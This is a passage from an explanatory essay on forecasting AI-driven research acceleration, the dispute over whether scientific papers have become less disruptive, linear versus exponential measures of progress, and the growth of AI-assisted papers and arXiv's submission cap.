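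AI research has fewer physical obstacles than biology because systems can quickly test changes to software. Its limits include the computing power that experiments use, and GovAI also cites a forecast that internet text will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current pace of progress. In mathematics and programming, developers already reduce the need for such text by letting models generate attempts and learn from those that pass a check. It is less clear how well this method would work where checking an answer takes months in a laboratory.

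### The time each development cycle takes

Jones's equation treats progress as continuous, as if each improvement immediately made every researcher better. In practice, developers have to design, train and deploy a new system before it can help build the next. Ord calls this delay the generation time and shows that it limits how explosive the process can be.

Ord also uses the letter r, but for the growth exponent 1 + λ − β in the equation for automated research. This exponent is above 1 whenever λ/β is, and in the continuous equation A then reaches infinity by a definite date. This can't happen if every cycle takes the same time, no matter how large the improvements are, because developers complete only a finite number of cycles by any given date and each cycle adds a finite amount.

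Growth could reach infinity by a definite date only if cycles shrank towards zero quickly enough. If the first cycle takes a year, the second half a year, the third a quarter of a year and so on, infinitely many fit into two years. But if they take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on, their total length grows without limit, and there is no such date.

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that the time between new AI systems can become arbitrarily short. If each system is 50 percent better than the last, and the time between systems falls from a year to a month, the rate of improvement rises from 1.5-fold to about 130-fold a year. If the interval then stays at a month, the rate stays constant too.

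Training a leading model can currently take three months or more. Eth and Davidson reply that more efficient methods will shorten training as AI improves, so training time need not stop the acceleration. GovAI adds that developers can keep improving the same model after its initial training, though it is unclear how far this can go. Ord accepts that cycles could become much shorter, but expects each kind of cycle to reach some minimum length.

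He therefore thinks an intelligence explosion would plausibly have several phases. Growth would speed up as AI took over the research and shortened the cycles, continue for a time at a much higher but constant percentage rate, and finally level off. Genewein and colleagues likewise call sustained hyperbolic growth, which would reach infinity in finite time, a strong assumption. They write that obstacles in finite systems usually bend the curve into an S-shape, but no one knows when that would happen for automated AI research.

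Ord still doesn't think automated research is safe. Even if AI only made progress ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade's worth of advances. He also warns that monthly growth rates of 10, 20 and then 30 percent would not show that AI was heading for infinity, since growth can keep accelerating without ever reaching it. Measurements over a limited period can't show how an explosion would end. He suggests requiring the leading companies to report the length of their development cycles.

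## Do newer papers change their fields less than older ones?

Both forecasts of automated research start from what human research has achieved. If each new paper changes its field less than papers used to, the growth of the literature overstates the growth of knowledge by more every year. The best-known attempt to test this uses the disruption index, which Kang and Fu also used to look for breakthroughs.

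### How the disruption index works

When a paper makes earlier work obsolete, later authors tend to cite it alone. When it builds on earlier work, they tend to cite both. To score a paper, one takes all the papers from the next few years (usually five) that cite either it or anything in its reference list, and counts three groups:

D = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

A paper's score is (F − B) / (F + B + R), where F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite only the references. The score runs from −1 for work that purely consolidates to 1 for work that purely disrupts. If eight later papers cite only the new paper, four cite both and eight cite only its references, the score is (8 − 4) / 20 = 0.2.

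James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62, because it replaced earlier models. Walter Kohn and Lu Sham's 1965 paper on a method for calculating electronic structure scores −0.22, because it applied theorems that physicists kept citing. Both papers led to Nobel prizes, so a low score doesn't mean a paper is unimportant.

### The decline in the average score

In *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, Park, Leahey and Funk (2023) scored the disruptiveness of about 25 million papers from 1945 to 2010 and 3.9 million US patents from 1976 to 2010. The average score for papers fell from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences and from 0.36 to 0 in the physical sciences. The drop in patent scores between 1980 and 2010 ranged from 79 percent in computing and communications to 92 percent in drugs and medicine, though a caption in the article gives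 93.5 and 96.4 percent. Much of the decline came early, and patent scores began to level off between 2000 and 2005.

They looked for the same trend in paper titles, where the number of different words, as a share of all words, fell by 76.5 to 88 percent, depending on the field. Verbs such as "produce" and "determine" gave way to verbs such as "improve" and "enhance". The change in verbs is suggestive, but the falling share of different words is weaker evidence, because that share tends to fall whenever a collection of text grows and common words recur. Milojević, who compared samples of equal size, found that titles covered a wider range of concepts over these decades.

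The decline also appeared in 635 Nobel-winning papers and in the journals *Nature*, *Science* and *PNAS*. Park and colleagues concluded that falling quality was not the cause, since the best work should then have kept its scores. This is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out errors in the index, which would affect famous papers too. They also argued against fishing-out, because they thought it unlikely that all fields would use up their easy discoveries at the same rate. But a measurement problem common to all fields would also produce similar trends.

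They attribute the decline to scientists drawing on a narrower part of what is known. Scientists increasingly cite their own work, older work and the same few famous papers. An earlier version of the study, *The decline of disruptive science and technology* (2021), suggested that scientists may spend too much effort on writing and too little on reading and thinking.

### Papers without references

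Critics attribute the decline to changes in databases and citation habits. The table shows how these changes would affect the paper in the example above, even if later researchers used it in the same way.

| Reference list in the database | Cite only the paper (F) | Cite both (B) | Cite only its references (R) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 8 | 4 | 8 | 0.2 |
| With one famous paper added | 8 | 4 | 68 | 0.05 |
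| With some older references missing | 10 | 2 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Missing altogether | 12 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A paper without references scores exactly 1 as soon as anyone cites it. In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) reported that a bug in plotting software had hidden 972,161 papers with this score from a chart in the 2023 study, although they still counted towards the averages. When Holst and colleagues removed works with this score, the decline for papers almost vanished and the decline for patents shrank substantially. They also checked random samples of works that scored 1 and were listed as having no references, and found that 93 percent of the papers and 98 percent of the patents did cite earlier work that the databases had failed to record. These omissions were more common among older works.

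A small number of papers that score exactly 1 can dominate the average. *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, a reply by Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), reports an average score of 0.040, with 4.3 percent of papers scoring exactly 1. If both figures describe the same sample, those papers contribute 0.043 to the average and the rest have an average score of about zero.

Park and colleagues object to deleting every paper without references, because some founding works really had none, such as Dennis Gabor's paper on holography. They also criticise SciSciNet, the database from which Holst and colleagues drew their sample, because it includes millions of editorials and obituaries and 456 *For Dummies* guides, none of which would be expected to cite anything. Of the 100 papers in Holst and colleagues' spot check, 48 were also in the Web of Science, the database used in the 2023 study.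 The Web of Science had references for 45 of them, and the study had excluded the other three. This answers the spot check well, but it doesn't explain why the decline also nearly vanished in the Web of Science when Holst and colleagues removed the papers scoring 1.

Park and colleagues then took a statistical model of their original data and added their critics' correction for papers that list no references. The score for papers still fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010, and the score for patents by 0.155 between 1980 and 2010. Park and colleagues stress that 0.082 is about the gap between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one. But in the original analysis the average score had fallen by 0.36 in the physical sciences and 0.48 in the social sciences, so only about a fifth of the decline for papers remains. And if Nobel-winning papers score only 0.09 above average on a scale from −1 to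 1, the index is a poor guide to how important a change of that size is.

Both sides also rewired the citations at random while keeping each paper's number of references and citations the same. Holst and colleagues found that the average score fell in the random networks almost exactly as it did in the real one. KQI has a similar problem. Park and colleagues replied that rewiring effectively preserves R. When they left R out of the formula, the average stayed flat in the random networks but fell in the real one. This result is better evidence of a real change in how scientists cite, although the change need not be a loss of originality.

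*Nature* published the critique and a reply on 12 August 2026. The critique's new title is more cautious and says that errors in the data "can partially drive" the decline. A statement from Vrije Universiteit Brussel (2026), where Holst works, still attributes almost all of the decline to such errors, but adds that this doesn't show that science is becoming more groundbreaking. INSEAD, Park's business school, maintains that the decline is large under the critics' own model. According to The Economist's *Maybe scientific progress isn’t slowing after all*, Holst and colleagues say they reconstructed the original Web of Science sample and confirmed their result, while Funk says they did so improperly. The Web of Science is not openly available, so outsiders cannot easily check.

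### Longer reference lists

Even a perfect database would leave a second problem. Scientists publish more papers each year and cite more works in each one, so the supply of citations grows faster than the number of papers. *The Memory of Science* compares this to monetary inflation and estimates that the yearly supply doubles about every 12 years. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2023), in *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation*, argue that this lowers the index automatically. They rewrite the formula as

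D = [(F − B) / (F + B)] ÷ [1 + R / (F + B)]

The first bracket lies between −1 and 1, but the second has no upper limit. The average paper cited nine works in the 1960s and 23 in the 2000s. A longer reference list is more likely to include a famous paper, and every paper that cites the famous one but not the new one adds to R. In the table above, one such reference cuts the score from 0.2 to 0.05. Petersen and colleagues found that scores in computer-generated networks remained stable without citation inflation.

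It is harder to determine how much of the decline longer reference lists explain. Among 3 million papers from 1990 to 2009, they estimated that going from five references to 50 lowered a paper's score by about 0.06. At that rate, going from nine to 23 would lower it by only about 0.02. But the estimate adjusts for the year of publication, so it leaves out much of the effect of other papers' lists growing too.

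Inflation of R also can't turn a positive score negative, so it can't explain a fall in the share of papers with positive scores. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists an analysis of 41 million papers that found such a fall, from nearly 50 percent in 1965 to under 20 percent in 2020. Longer reference lists may still have contributed to it. An author who cites 50 works is more likely than one who cites ten to cite both a paper and something it built on, which puts the citing paper in B instead of F. More self-citation has the same effect.

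*The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, 2024) compared ordinary articles in *PNAS* with those in *PNAS Plus*, a longer online format. The two kinds of article were nearly alike apart from length, and the comparison supported the claim that longer reference lists reduce the disruption score. Petersen and colleagues then adjusted for such differences across 7.8 million articles from 1995 to 2015. They found that disruptiveness rose slightly after 2005, though they considered the overall trend no larger than noise.

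Wu and colleagues reply that this period begins after the steepest part of the decline, and that the sample leaves out papers with fewer than ten references, where disruptive work may be concentrated. Both points are fair. The result provides little evidence about the years before 1995, but it counts against the idea that science has been rapidly losing originality in recent decades.

### Patents at the edge of the data

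The patent data start in 1976, which creates a version of the missing-reference problem. A patent from 1980 may cite mostly patents from the 1960s and early 1970s, which the database does not contain. A later patent that cites both the 1980 patent and one of those predecessors therefore appears to cite only the 1980 patent. Far fewer references are missing for a patent from 2005, so scores fall over time even if inventors cite earlier work as they did before.

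Macher, Rutzer and Weder (2023) made this objection in *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents*. According to Petersen and colleagues' summary of the results, restoring the missing references greatly reduces the decline, and disruption has increased in several fields central to information technology. Wu and colleagues also list a rebound in highly disruptive patents after 2008.

*Towards Measuring Disruptive Innovation Across Countries* (2026) shows that gaps in patent data can raise or lower the score, depending on which citations are missing. For instance, if the database lacks a later patent that cites only the new invention, F falls and so does the score. Researchers therefore have to restore the missing data to find the size and direction of the error.

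### Other signs of declining disruption

In *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?*, Wu and colleagues, including Park, Leahey and Funk, collected 105 studies, most of which report a decline. The studies cover subjects as varied as legal cases, mobile phones, Brazilian dance music and Japanese woodblock prints. But most of them use the same index or a close relative, often with the same databases, and studies that share a flaw don't count as separate confirmations of the decline.

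Studies that don't use citations are more informative, but they can have the same problem at the start of their data. One applied a disruption index based on similarity between models to cars sold between 2014 and 2023. The first models in such a dataset have no predecessors to resemble, so they may look disruptive for the same reason as the early patents. A text analysis of US patents found that their average disruptive potential had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by 2010. This decline is harder to explain by missing references, though changing fashions in patent language could have contributed.

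The inventory also contains exceptions, such as rising disruption in fetal surgery and, after 2014, in AI research. Wu and colleagues argue that a purely mechanical error would not produce such variation. The variation shows that the index responds to something besides the growth of the literature, but not how much of the overall decline is real.

A different measure gives a similarly ambiguous result. In *Opening Knowledge Gaps Drives Scientific Progress* (2025), Kedrick, Yang and colleagues looked for papers that connect two concepts for the first time and so close a ring of linked concepts around an unexplored area. One was Leonard Adleman's 1994 paper showing that DNA could be used to solve a mathematical problem. Such papers make up 0.84 percent of the literature, twice the proportion expected by chance, and their share has fallen since about 1930. But the share also fell when the researchers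 shuffled the concepts among papers, so at least some of the decline comes from the growth of the concept network.

### Crowded fields

In *Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans (2021) compared fields of different sizes. For each field and year, they ranked the 50 most-cited papers and correlated that ranking with the next year's. A correlation of 1 means the order did not change. They also measured how unequally citations were distributed.

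Chu and Evans (2021) found that as a field publishes more papers a year, the ranking of its most-cited papers changes less, and a larger share of citations goes to papers that are already famous. New papers become less likely to disrupt existing work or to become highly cited. Those that do become highly cited don't do so by gradually gathering attention.

Their explanation is that readers run out of time. Physics Today's *It's all too much* (2021) describes researchers who compare new papers with existing paradigms instead of judging them on their merits. Suppose everyone reads 200 new papers a year, chosen at random. In a field that publishes 1,000, about ten of any 50 colleagues will have read a given paper and can discuss it. In a field that publishes 100,000, probably none of them will have read it. The paper may have just as many readers in total, because the larger field employs more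 people, but they are scattered. Researchers then have in common only the works that everyone already knows, and they cite those works to show where their own belongs.

Some evidence on citation habits fits this account. *The Memory of Science* found that the share of references going to works between about six and 50 years old rose by roughly a quarter over the decades it studied, so attention moved away from the newest papers. But it also found that citations became more evenly spread among papers published in the same year, mainly because fewer papers went uncited. Both findings can be true if nearly every paper gets a few citations while the established classics keep their lead. A result from Park and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the theory. They found that, within fields, papers became more disruptive as the stock of papers grew, although patents became less disruptive.

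The size of a field is also hard to separate from its age. Chu and Evans acknowledge in their supplementary information that a young field may explore many directions, settle on a productive set of ideas and then grow because of them. The field's classic papers would then be a cause of its growth rather than a result of overcrowding.

Sobkowicz (2026), in *Below the Surface*, adds that reviewers and funders may select against original work before other scientists can read it. The paper cites a field experiment in which grant evaluators gave the most novel proposals lower ratings. Giving scientists more time to read would not solve that problem.

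### A model of innovation and assimilation

Relying on known work is not necessarily a failure. *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities* (Nunn, Horner and colleagues, 2026) models a community of N researchers climbing a ladder of knowledge. Each researcher acts at random moments, on average once per unit of time. They either innovate, which takes them up one step, or assimilate, which means copying the knowledge of a colleague who is further ahead.

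In the version with full information, researchers who are behind always copy the leader, and only those at the front innovate. Each time someone reaches a new step, that person is alone there. Others catch up one by one until somebody at the front happens to act again. The probability that n actions pass without an innovation is

(1 − 1/N)(1 − 2/N) … (1 − n/N) ≈ e^(−n²/2N)

The typical wait is therefore proportional to √N actions. The community performs N actions per unit of time, so it climbs about √(2N/π) steps in that time. Dividing by N gives the share of actions that are innovations, about √(2/(πN)).

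| Researchers | Steps per unit of time | Share of actions that innovate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 8% |
| 10,000 | 80 | 0.8% |

A community 100 times larger advances ten times as fast, while the share of researchers who innovate falls to a tenth of what it was. Progress per researcher falls even though no step is harder than the one before. Nunn and colleagues say this may complicate Bloom's conclusion that ideas are getting harder to find. In this version, a thousandfold increase in researchers would speed up progress about 32-fold.

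The result is much worse when researchers don't know who is ahead. If they spend half their time innovating and half consulting a random colleague, one person alone climbs half a step per unit of time and two people climb 0.72 steps. The model's formula gives an upper limit of 1.36 steps, however many researchers join. In simulations, larger communities did best when their members spent less time innovating and more learning from others.

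The model leaves out failed experiments, disagreement and competing lines of research, so its numbers are not estimates for real science. But it shows why the share of original work is a poor measure of progress. In the model with full information, the share falls because researchers efficiently keep up with a faster-moving field, whereas Chu and Evans attribute the fall to new ideas failing to gain attention. The number of innovations per year distinguishes the two cases, since it rises in the first and may stagnate in the second.

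### Fewer disruptive papers and steady progress

Park and colleagues found that the number of highly disruptive papers published each year stayed nearly constant between 1945 and 2010. If a field publishes 100 such papers a year while its total output grows from 1,000 to 10,000, their share drops from 10 percent to 1 percent, but new directions open up as often as before. By this count, the total number of disruptive ideas grows linearly while the literature grows exponentially. The count still needs checking, because every paper whose references are missing from a database is counted among the most disruptive.

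Consolidating work can also add a great deal to knowledge. David Baltimore's 1970 paper on how viruses with RNA genomes can pass genetic information to DNA scores −0.55, though it won him a Nobel prize. When researchers confirm a good theory, extend it and put it to use, their field will have low scores, but they may be learning faster than researchers in a field that keeps replacing its foundations.

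The evidence better supports a modest decline in disruptiveness since 1945, much of it before the 1990s, than the original figure of more than 90 percent. Changing citation habits probably explain some of the decline that remains. Someone who used the original figure to discount recent papers would therefore greatly underestimate how much they contribute.

Better data could settle the part of the dispute about citations. Researchers could draw a random sample of research articles from each decade, then fill in missing references from the original documents and add any missing later citations to the articles. They could then recalculate the scores many times, each time cutting the reference lists at random to the same length. If the scores still fell, missing references and longer lists could not explain the decline. Specialists would still have to read the papers to find out whether they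 also contribute less.

The best tests of Chu and Evans's theory would be fields whose output changed abruptly for outside reasons, such as a sudden cut in funding. If overcrowding entrenches the classics, new papers should displace them more easily when output shrinks, even though the field has grown older.

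## Should progress be counted in equal steps or in percentages?

A field that opens the same number of new directions every year makes steady progress in absolute terms but slows down in percentage terms. Much of the argument over linear and exponential growth is likewise about how to count. If a quantity doubles every year, its base-2 logarithm rises by one every year, so two people can agree on every measurement while one calls the growth exponential, based on the quantity, and the other calls it linear, based on the logarithm.

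The choice matters more when we divide progress by effort. Bloom and colleagues studied computer chips from 1971 to 2014. In those 43 years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, and research effort rose 18-fold. The natural logarithm of the number of transistors grew by 0.35 a year (ln 2 ÷ 2), and the logarithm of effort grew by 0.07 a year (ln 18 ÷ 43).

The percentage gain in transistors stayed the same each year while the number of researchers grew, so the percentage gain per researcher fell by about 7 percent a year. But because the total was growing, the same percentage gain meant that engineers added more transistors each year. The number they added grew at the same continuous rate as the total, 0.35 a year. Subtracting the researchers' growth rate of 0.07 leaves 0.28, so the number of transistors added per researcher rose by about 32 percent a year.

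| Unit of progress | Progress per year, 1971 to 2014 | Progress per researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Doublings of transistors per chip | unchanged | fell 18-fold |
| Transistors added per chip | rose 3-million-fold | rose 165,000-fold |

We can't learn much from either row about how inventive the engineers were. The engineers of 2014 started from chips with about three million times as many transistors as the earlier engineers did, so each transistor they added seems to have taken little effort and each doubling a lot.

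Corn is a simpler case because research effort hardly changed. Clancy reports that US agricultural research as a whole (unlike research on corn seed) stayed roughly constant between 1980 and 2008, while corn yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre a year, from roughly 100 bushels to roughly 150. The annual growth rate therefore fell from 1.5 to 1 percent. This means research productivity fell by a third if progress is counted in percentages, but did not fall if it is counted in bushels.

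### Why growth theory uses percentages

Bloom and colleagues admit that the units of ideas are hard to pin down. They define an idea so that a constant flow of ideas produces constant percentage growth, and they call this "just a convenient definition". In *Should-Read*, a short comment on their paper, the economist Brad DeLong (2017) asked why this definition should be the benchmark.

Economists count progress in percentages partly because the standard models require steady percentage growth in technology to produce steady percentage growth in income per person. A better reason is that any number of people can use an idea at once, so its value grows with the economy that uses it. A method that saves 1 percent of fuel saves more fuel in a country that burns more. Percentages also make it possible to compare progress in corn and computer chips, which are measured in different units.

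Bloom and colleagues made an exception for medicine, where they counted years of life because life expectancy in the United States has risen by a fairly steady 1.8 years per decade. Equal steps make sense when people care about the steps themselves, which is much clearer for years of life than for transistors.

### The evidence for equal steps

Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, argues that total factor productivity, the measure for which economists most often assume exponential growth, grows linearly. If US productivity is set at 1 in 1947, it has risen by about 0.0245 every year since. That increase was 2.45 percent at first, about 1.2 percent after some 40 years, when productivity had doubled, and 1 percent after 60. On this view, the productivity slowdown that economists have tried to explain comes from expecting growth to be exponential.

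Philippon fitted a straight line and an exponential to data from 1947 to 1983, and both matched well. He then used each to predict 1984 to 2019. The line's predictions were close, but the exponential's were too high. In data for 23 countries going back to 1890, the exponential's ten-year forecasts had errors 30 to 60 percent larger than the line's.

Incomes still grow when productivity rises in equal steps. As productivity rises, firms invest in more equipment, so output per hour grows by a larger amount each year even while its growth rate gradually falls towards zero.

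The slope of the line also changes over time. Philippon finds one break in the US record, around 1930, and two earlier ones in British income per person, one between 1650 and 1700 and the other around 1830. He links such breaks to technologies used throughout the economy, such as electricity.

The Roots of Progress' *Is growth linear, not exponential?* accepts the evidence for the twentieth century but finds the account of the breaks incomplete. Philippon suggests that they arrive at random, with a chance of roughly 0.5 to 1 percent a year. Over the very long run growth has been faster than exponential, so the breaks would have to come closer together or get bigger, and the model doesn't explain why they would. It is also odd that computers have not yet produced a break. This gap is serious for anyone forecasting the effects of AI, because they need to know whether AI will cause the next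 one.

*Report likelihood ratios*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that Philippon never calculated how much more probable the data are under one model than under the other. It also disputes the use of total factor productivity as a proxy for technology. *Is Growth Additive?* by Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) has since answered the statistical objection. (Callum Jones is not the Charles Jones of the research equation.) It starts with a 90 percent weight on the exponential model, then adjusts the weight according to how well each model predicted US productivity ten years ahead. The data up to 1960 did little to distinguish the models. From the 1970s the weight shifted to the straight-line model, which had almost all of it by 2022.

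Such a test also rewards a model for predicting the size of random fluctuations, so Jones and colleagues compared the central forecasts separately. The straight line had less than half the mean squared error of the exponential. It also did better in 22 of the 23 countries, though they name Ireland as the exception in the text and show Greece in the table. They concede they could not reject a curve gentler than the exponential, and in the abstract of the NBER version they limit their strongest claim to the United States.

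There is a good case that US economic productivity has grown in a nearly straight line since the Second World War, but that would still mean researchers have become less productive. Research effort has grown by an average of 4.3 percent a year since the 1930s, or about 13-fold over 60 years. If economic productivity rose in equal steps, each researcher's contribution fell about 13-fold. Measured in percentages, it fell a little over 30-fold. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their model "does not solve the research productivity puzzle". Counting in equal steps instead of percentages turns a fall in research productivity into a rise for chips, but only makes the fall smaller for the whole economy.

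### The unit a forecast needs

In the feedback argument, better software matters because it supplies more research labour. A forecast therefore needs a unit in which doubling A, the efficiency of the software, doubles the labour that the same computers can supply. Neither a count of papers nor the knowledge quantification index provides such a unit. A laboratory could publish twice as many papers without being able to run more copies of its system, or double the number of copies it can run by using a training method it never publishes.

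Percentage growth still depends on the unit of measurement. Halving the width of a transistor lets four times as many fit into the same area, but only twice as many along a line. Counting transistors along a line would therefore give half the growth rate for the same chips. The ratio r, which for chips is the growth rate of technology divided by that of effort, would drop from about 5 to about 2.6. The rule that progress accelerates when r exceeds 1 holds only if the unit of technology is proportional to labour.

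Linear progress in the past does not imply linear progress in the future. Suppose a company with a fixed staff improves its software's efficiency by the same amount every year. If the software then takes over the research, the workforce grows in proportion to efficiency, and so does each year's improvement. Growth becomes exponential even though ideas are no easier to find. If the company had needed a growing staff to keep the yearly improvements equal, growth after automation would be slower than exponential. The shape of the progress curve is therefore of little use for forecasting without a record of the research effort that produced it.

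Measuring the amount of labour leaves out how capable the workers are. Ord points out that a model of efficiency describes a "labour explosion", with more workers of the same ability. He treats it as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent. But efficiency could rise without limit while AI remained poor at tasks whose results no program can check.

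Modelling intelligence itself is harder. Researchers disagree about what it is. François Chollet, for example, defines it as the ability to learn new skills efficiently, which a test of existing skills may miss. Ord notes that even if everyone agreed on how to rank AI systems, they would still need to decide how far apart to place them.

Some conclusions hold whether a forecaster uses a quantity or its logarithm. If the quantity would reach infinity by a certain date, so would its logarithm. But whether growth is faster than exponential can depend on which one the forecaster uses. If the number of doublings per year doubles every year, the quantity grows faster than exponentially, while its logarithm grows only exponentially.

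### One AI trend on several scales

The same trend in AI progress can look quite different depending on which of the usual measures is used. In the invented example below, a system makes mistakes at random, and the average time it works between mistakes doubles every year. That time determines its success rate on eight-hour tasks. Prediction loss, which measures how badly a language model predicts text, is assumed to fall by 10 percent a year.

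| Year | Hours between mistakes | Doublings so far | Success on eight-hour tasks | Prediction loss (bits per word) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 3.00 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2% | 2.70 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 14% | 2.43 |
| 3 | 8 | 3 | 37% | 2.19 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 61% | 1.97 |
| 5 | 32 | 5 | 78% | 1.77 |
| 6 | 64 | 6 | 88% | 1.59 |
| 7 | 128 | 7 | 94% | 1.43 |

The hours grow exponentially, so the number of doublings grows linearly. The success rate, which works like a benchmark score, barely rises at first, then jumps by more than 20 points a year and finally flattens near 100 percent. Prediction loss falls by less each year. Someone who followed only the benchmark might report a breakthrough in year 4 and a plateau in year 7, although the system improved at the same pace throughout.

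A language model's loss is a logarithm. Each one-bit drop in loss halves the number of equally likely words the model is in effect choosing between, so a slowing decline in loss can accompany either a large or a small practical improvement.

METR's widely used time horizon rates AI systems by how long their tasks would take a person. Ord compares it to the average time between failures. In principle it could reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening, because an infinite value would only mean that a system had become perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test. The system might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning. Ord likens this to the edge of a black hole, where the equations of 1916 gave an infinite value that physicists later traced to their choice of coordinates.

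None of the columns measures how much research labour the system supplies. Going from eight hours to 16 might let one person supervise twice as many AI systems, or it might change very little if the hard part of the research is deciding which experiment to run. To convert any of these scores into A in the equation, a forecaster would need to find out how many extra human researchers would produce the same gain in the pace of research.

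## Is AI adding knowledge or only papers?

AI has already increased the number of papers researchers write. It is harder to tell whether AI has increased what people know, partly because it now helps write most papers, including many that report ordinary research.

### How much of the literature AI helps to write

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use certain words more often than people do. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) uses 379 of these words, including "delves" and "potential", to estimate how many biomedical papers were written with help from AI. It analyses the full texts of 1.19 million open-access papers published between 2017 and 2025 in PubMed Central, a US government archive.

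For each word, they measured the share of papers that contained it, fitted a straight line to the years 2018 to 2022 and extended the line to estimate how common the word would have become without AI. By December 2025, "these" should have appeared in 33 percent of abstracts, but it appeared in 50 percent. About a third of the abstracts that AI edited would have contained the word anyway, so a rise of 17 points means that AI helped with at least 25 percent of abstracts. If q is the observed share and p is the expected share, the rule is

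share of papers with AI help ≥ (q − p) / (1 − p)

Counting the papers that contain one word typical of AI misses most AI-assisted papers, because AI doesn't use that word every time. Holzwarth and colleagues therefore counted papers that contained at least one word from a larger set, and chose the set that gave the highest reliable minimum for the share of papers written with AI help. They treat this minimum as an estimate of the true share, because nearly every AI-assisted paper should contain at least one of so many words. On simulated data, the method came within two percentage points of the true share.

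AI helped with an estimated 19 percent of papers in 2023, 52 percent in 2024, 77 percent in 2025 and 89 percent in December 2025. In passages of equal length, authors used AI about twice as often to discuss results as to describe methods. The share for 2025 was 37 percent in countries where most people speak English as their first language and 72 percent elsewhere.

The main weakness is the extended line. People who read a lot of AI-written text may pick up its vocabulary, which would make the estimate too high. Authors who avoid words that readers associate with AI would make it too low. Both effects get stronger with time, so the figure for 2024 is more reliable than the one for December 2025. The results agree with a mid-2025 survey in which more than 70 percent of respondents said they used AI for help with writing.

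A paper in which AI polished one paragraph also counts the same as a paper that AI wrote entirely. The figures therefore measure how widely authors use AI, but not how many papers exist because of it. Even Reviewer3's unusually high figure for article growth in 2025 was only 11.9 percent. If other fields resemble biomedicine, people would have written most AI-assisted papers anyway.

*LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) compared papers with and without AI help among 69,209 articles in health informatics, and concluded that such help is not simply a marker of lower quality. Invented references are a better sign of carelessness than AI help. The Next Web describes an audit in *The Lancet* of 2.5 million biomedical papers, in which one paper in 2,828 had at least one fake reference in 2023 and one in 277 did in early 2026. The share rose tenfold in about three years, but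 more than 99 percent of papers still had no fake references.

### Submissions and the arXiv cap

The number of papers has grown fastest on arXiv, the largest server for preprints, which are papers that authors post without waiting for peer review. arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026 (Boboris, 2026, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*). The doubling time of monthly submissions fell from about seven and a half years to about two.

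On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two new submissions a month and three under consideration at a time. Boboris calls this a stopgap. Before AI, the time needed to write a paper limited how many anyone could submit, and volunteer moderators only had to restrain the few who far exceeded that limit. September's submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets. Gault (2026) quotes Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, as saying that a fairly small proportion of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up much of the moderators' time, so good papers can wait for days or weeks. arXiv also reported more papers of narrow scope and more studies split into several articles.

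In the year before the cap, arXiv stopped accepting most review articles and position papers in computer science, required new authors to be endorsed by an established one, and threatened a one-year ban for anyone who submitted careless AI-written work.

Submissions rose again in the first month of the cap, to a record 42,152 (Times Higher Education, *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap*, 2026). This may be because most of the growth comes from people who submit only one or two papers a month, or because coauthors share out the submissions. The cap applies only to the person who submits a paper, so the astrophysics blog telescoper (2026) predicts that large collaborations will get round it by taking turns.

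Avasthi (2026) objects to the cap itself. She argues that AI and automated laboratories let a scientist move from one question to the next in days instead of months, and that a limit based on moderators' time ties the growth of the scientific record to how fast volunteers can work. The criticism is fair, because the cap treats a researcher's third paper the same whether it is good or bad. But removing the cap would not give moderators more time, and a paper that nobody has time to examine adds little to what the community knows.

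Journals are also receiving more papers. Hansen (2026) reports in *The Pressure Point* that ScholarOne, a submission system many journals use, handled 3.86 million submissions in 2025, 7 percent more than in 2024. Submissions in the first quarter of 2026 were 33 percent higher than in the same quarter of 2025. For every paper they accept, editors now reject 2.49 without sending them to reviewers, up from 1.69 in 2022. Many of the extra papers therefore seem weak, although editors with more papers to read may also have become quicker to reject them.

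Anna Wexler, who edits a bioethics journal, says in Marketplace's *AI in academic journal submissions is hurting the credibility of research itself* (2026) that AI makes articles look polished, "but the underlying argument isn't quite there". The editors of *Learning, Media and Technology* expect more than 2,000 submissions this year. In *What we talk about when we talk about LLM-assisted journal articles*, Belshaw (2026) accuses the editors of blaming individual authors for a system that rewards people for publishing as much as they can.

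Economics is an exception that helps separate the effect of AI writing from other causes. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *AI in journals, conferences, and submissions*, estimates that AI helped write 25 to 50 percent of economics working papers by the summer of 2026. The number of working papers has grown substantially, but submissions to economics journals and conferences have grown much less. By contrast, submissions to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, rose from 7,243 for the 2024 meeting to about 20,000 for 2026.

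Goldsmith-Pinkham suggests that AI researchers have both new questions and new tools, whereas economists have only the new tools. He also thinks that economists find it harder to submit a paper they barely understand because they present and defend their work in person. An interviewer asked authors about ten papers that ICLR had rejected without review, and only one group could answer every question about their own work. The interviewer had chosen suspicious cases, so the results can't be used to estimate how common the problem is.

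### Researchers who adopt AI write more papers

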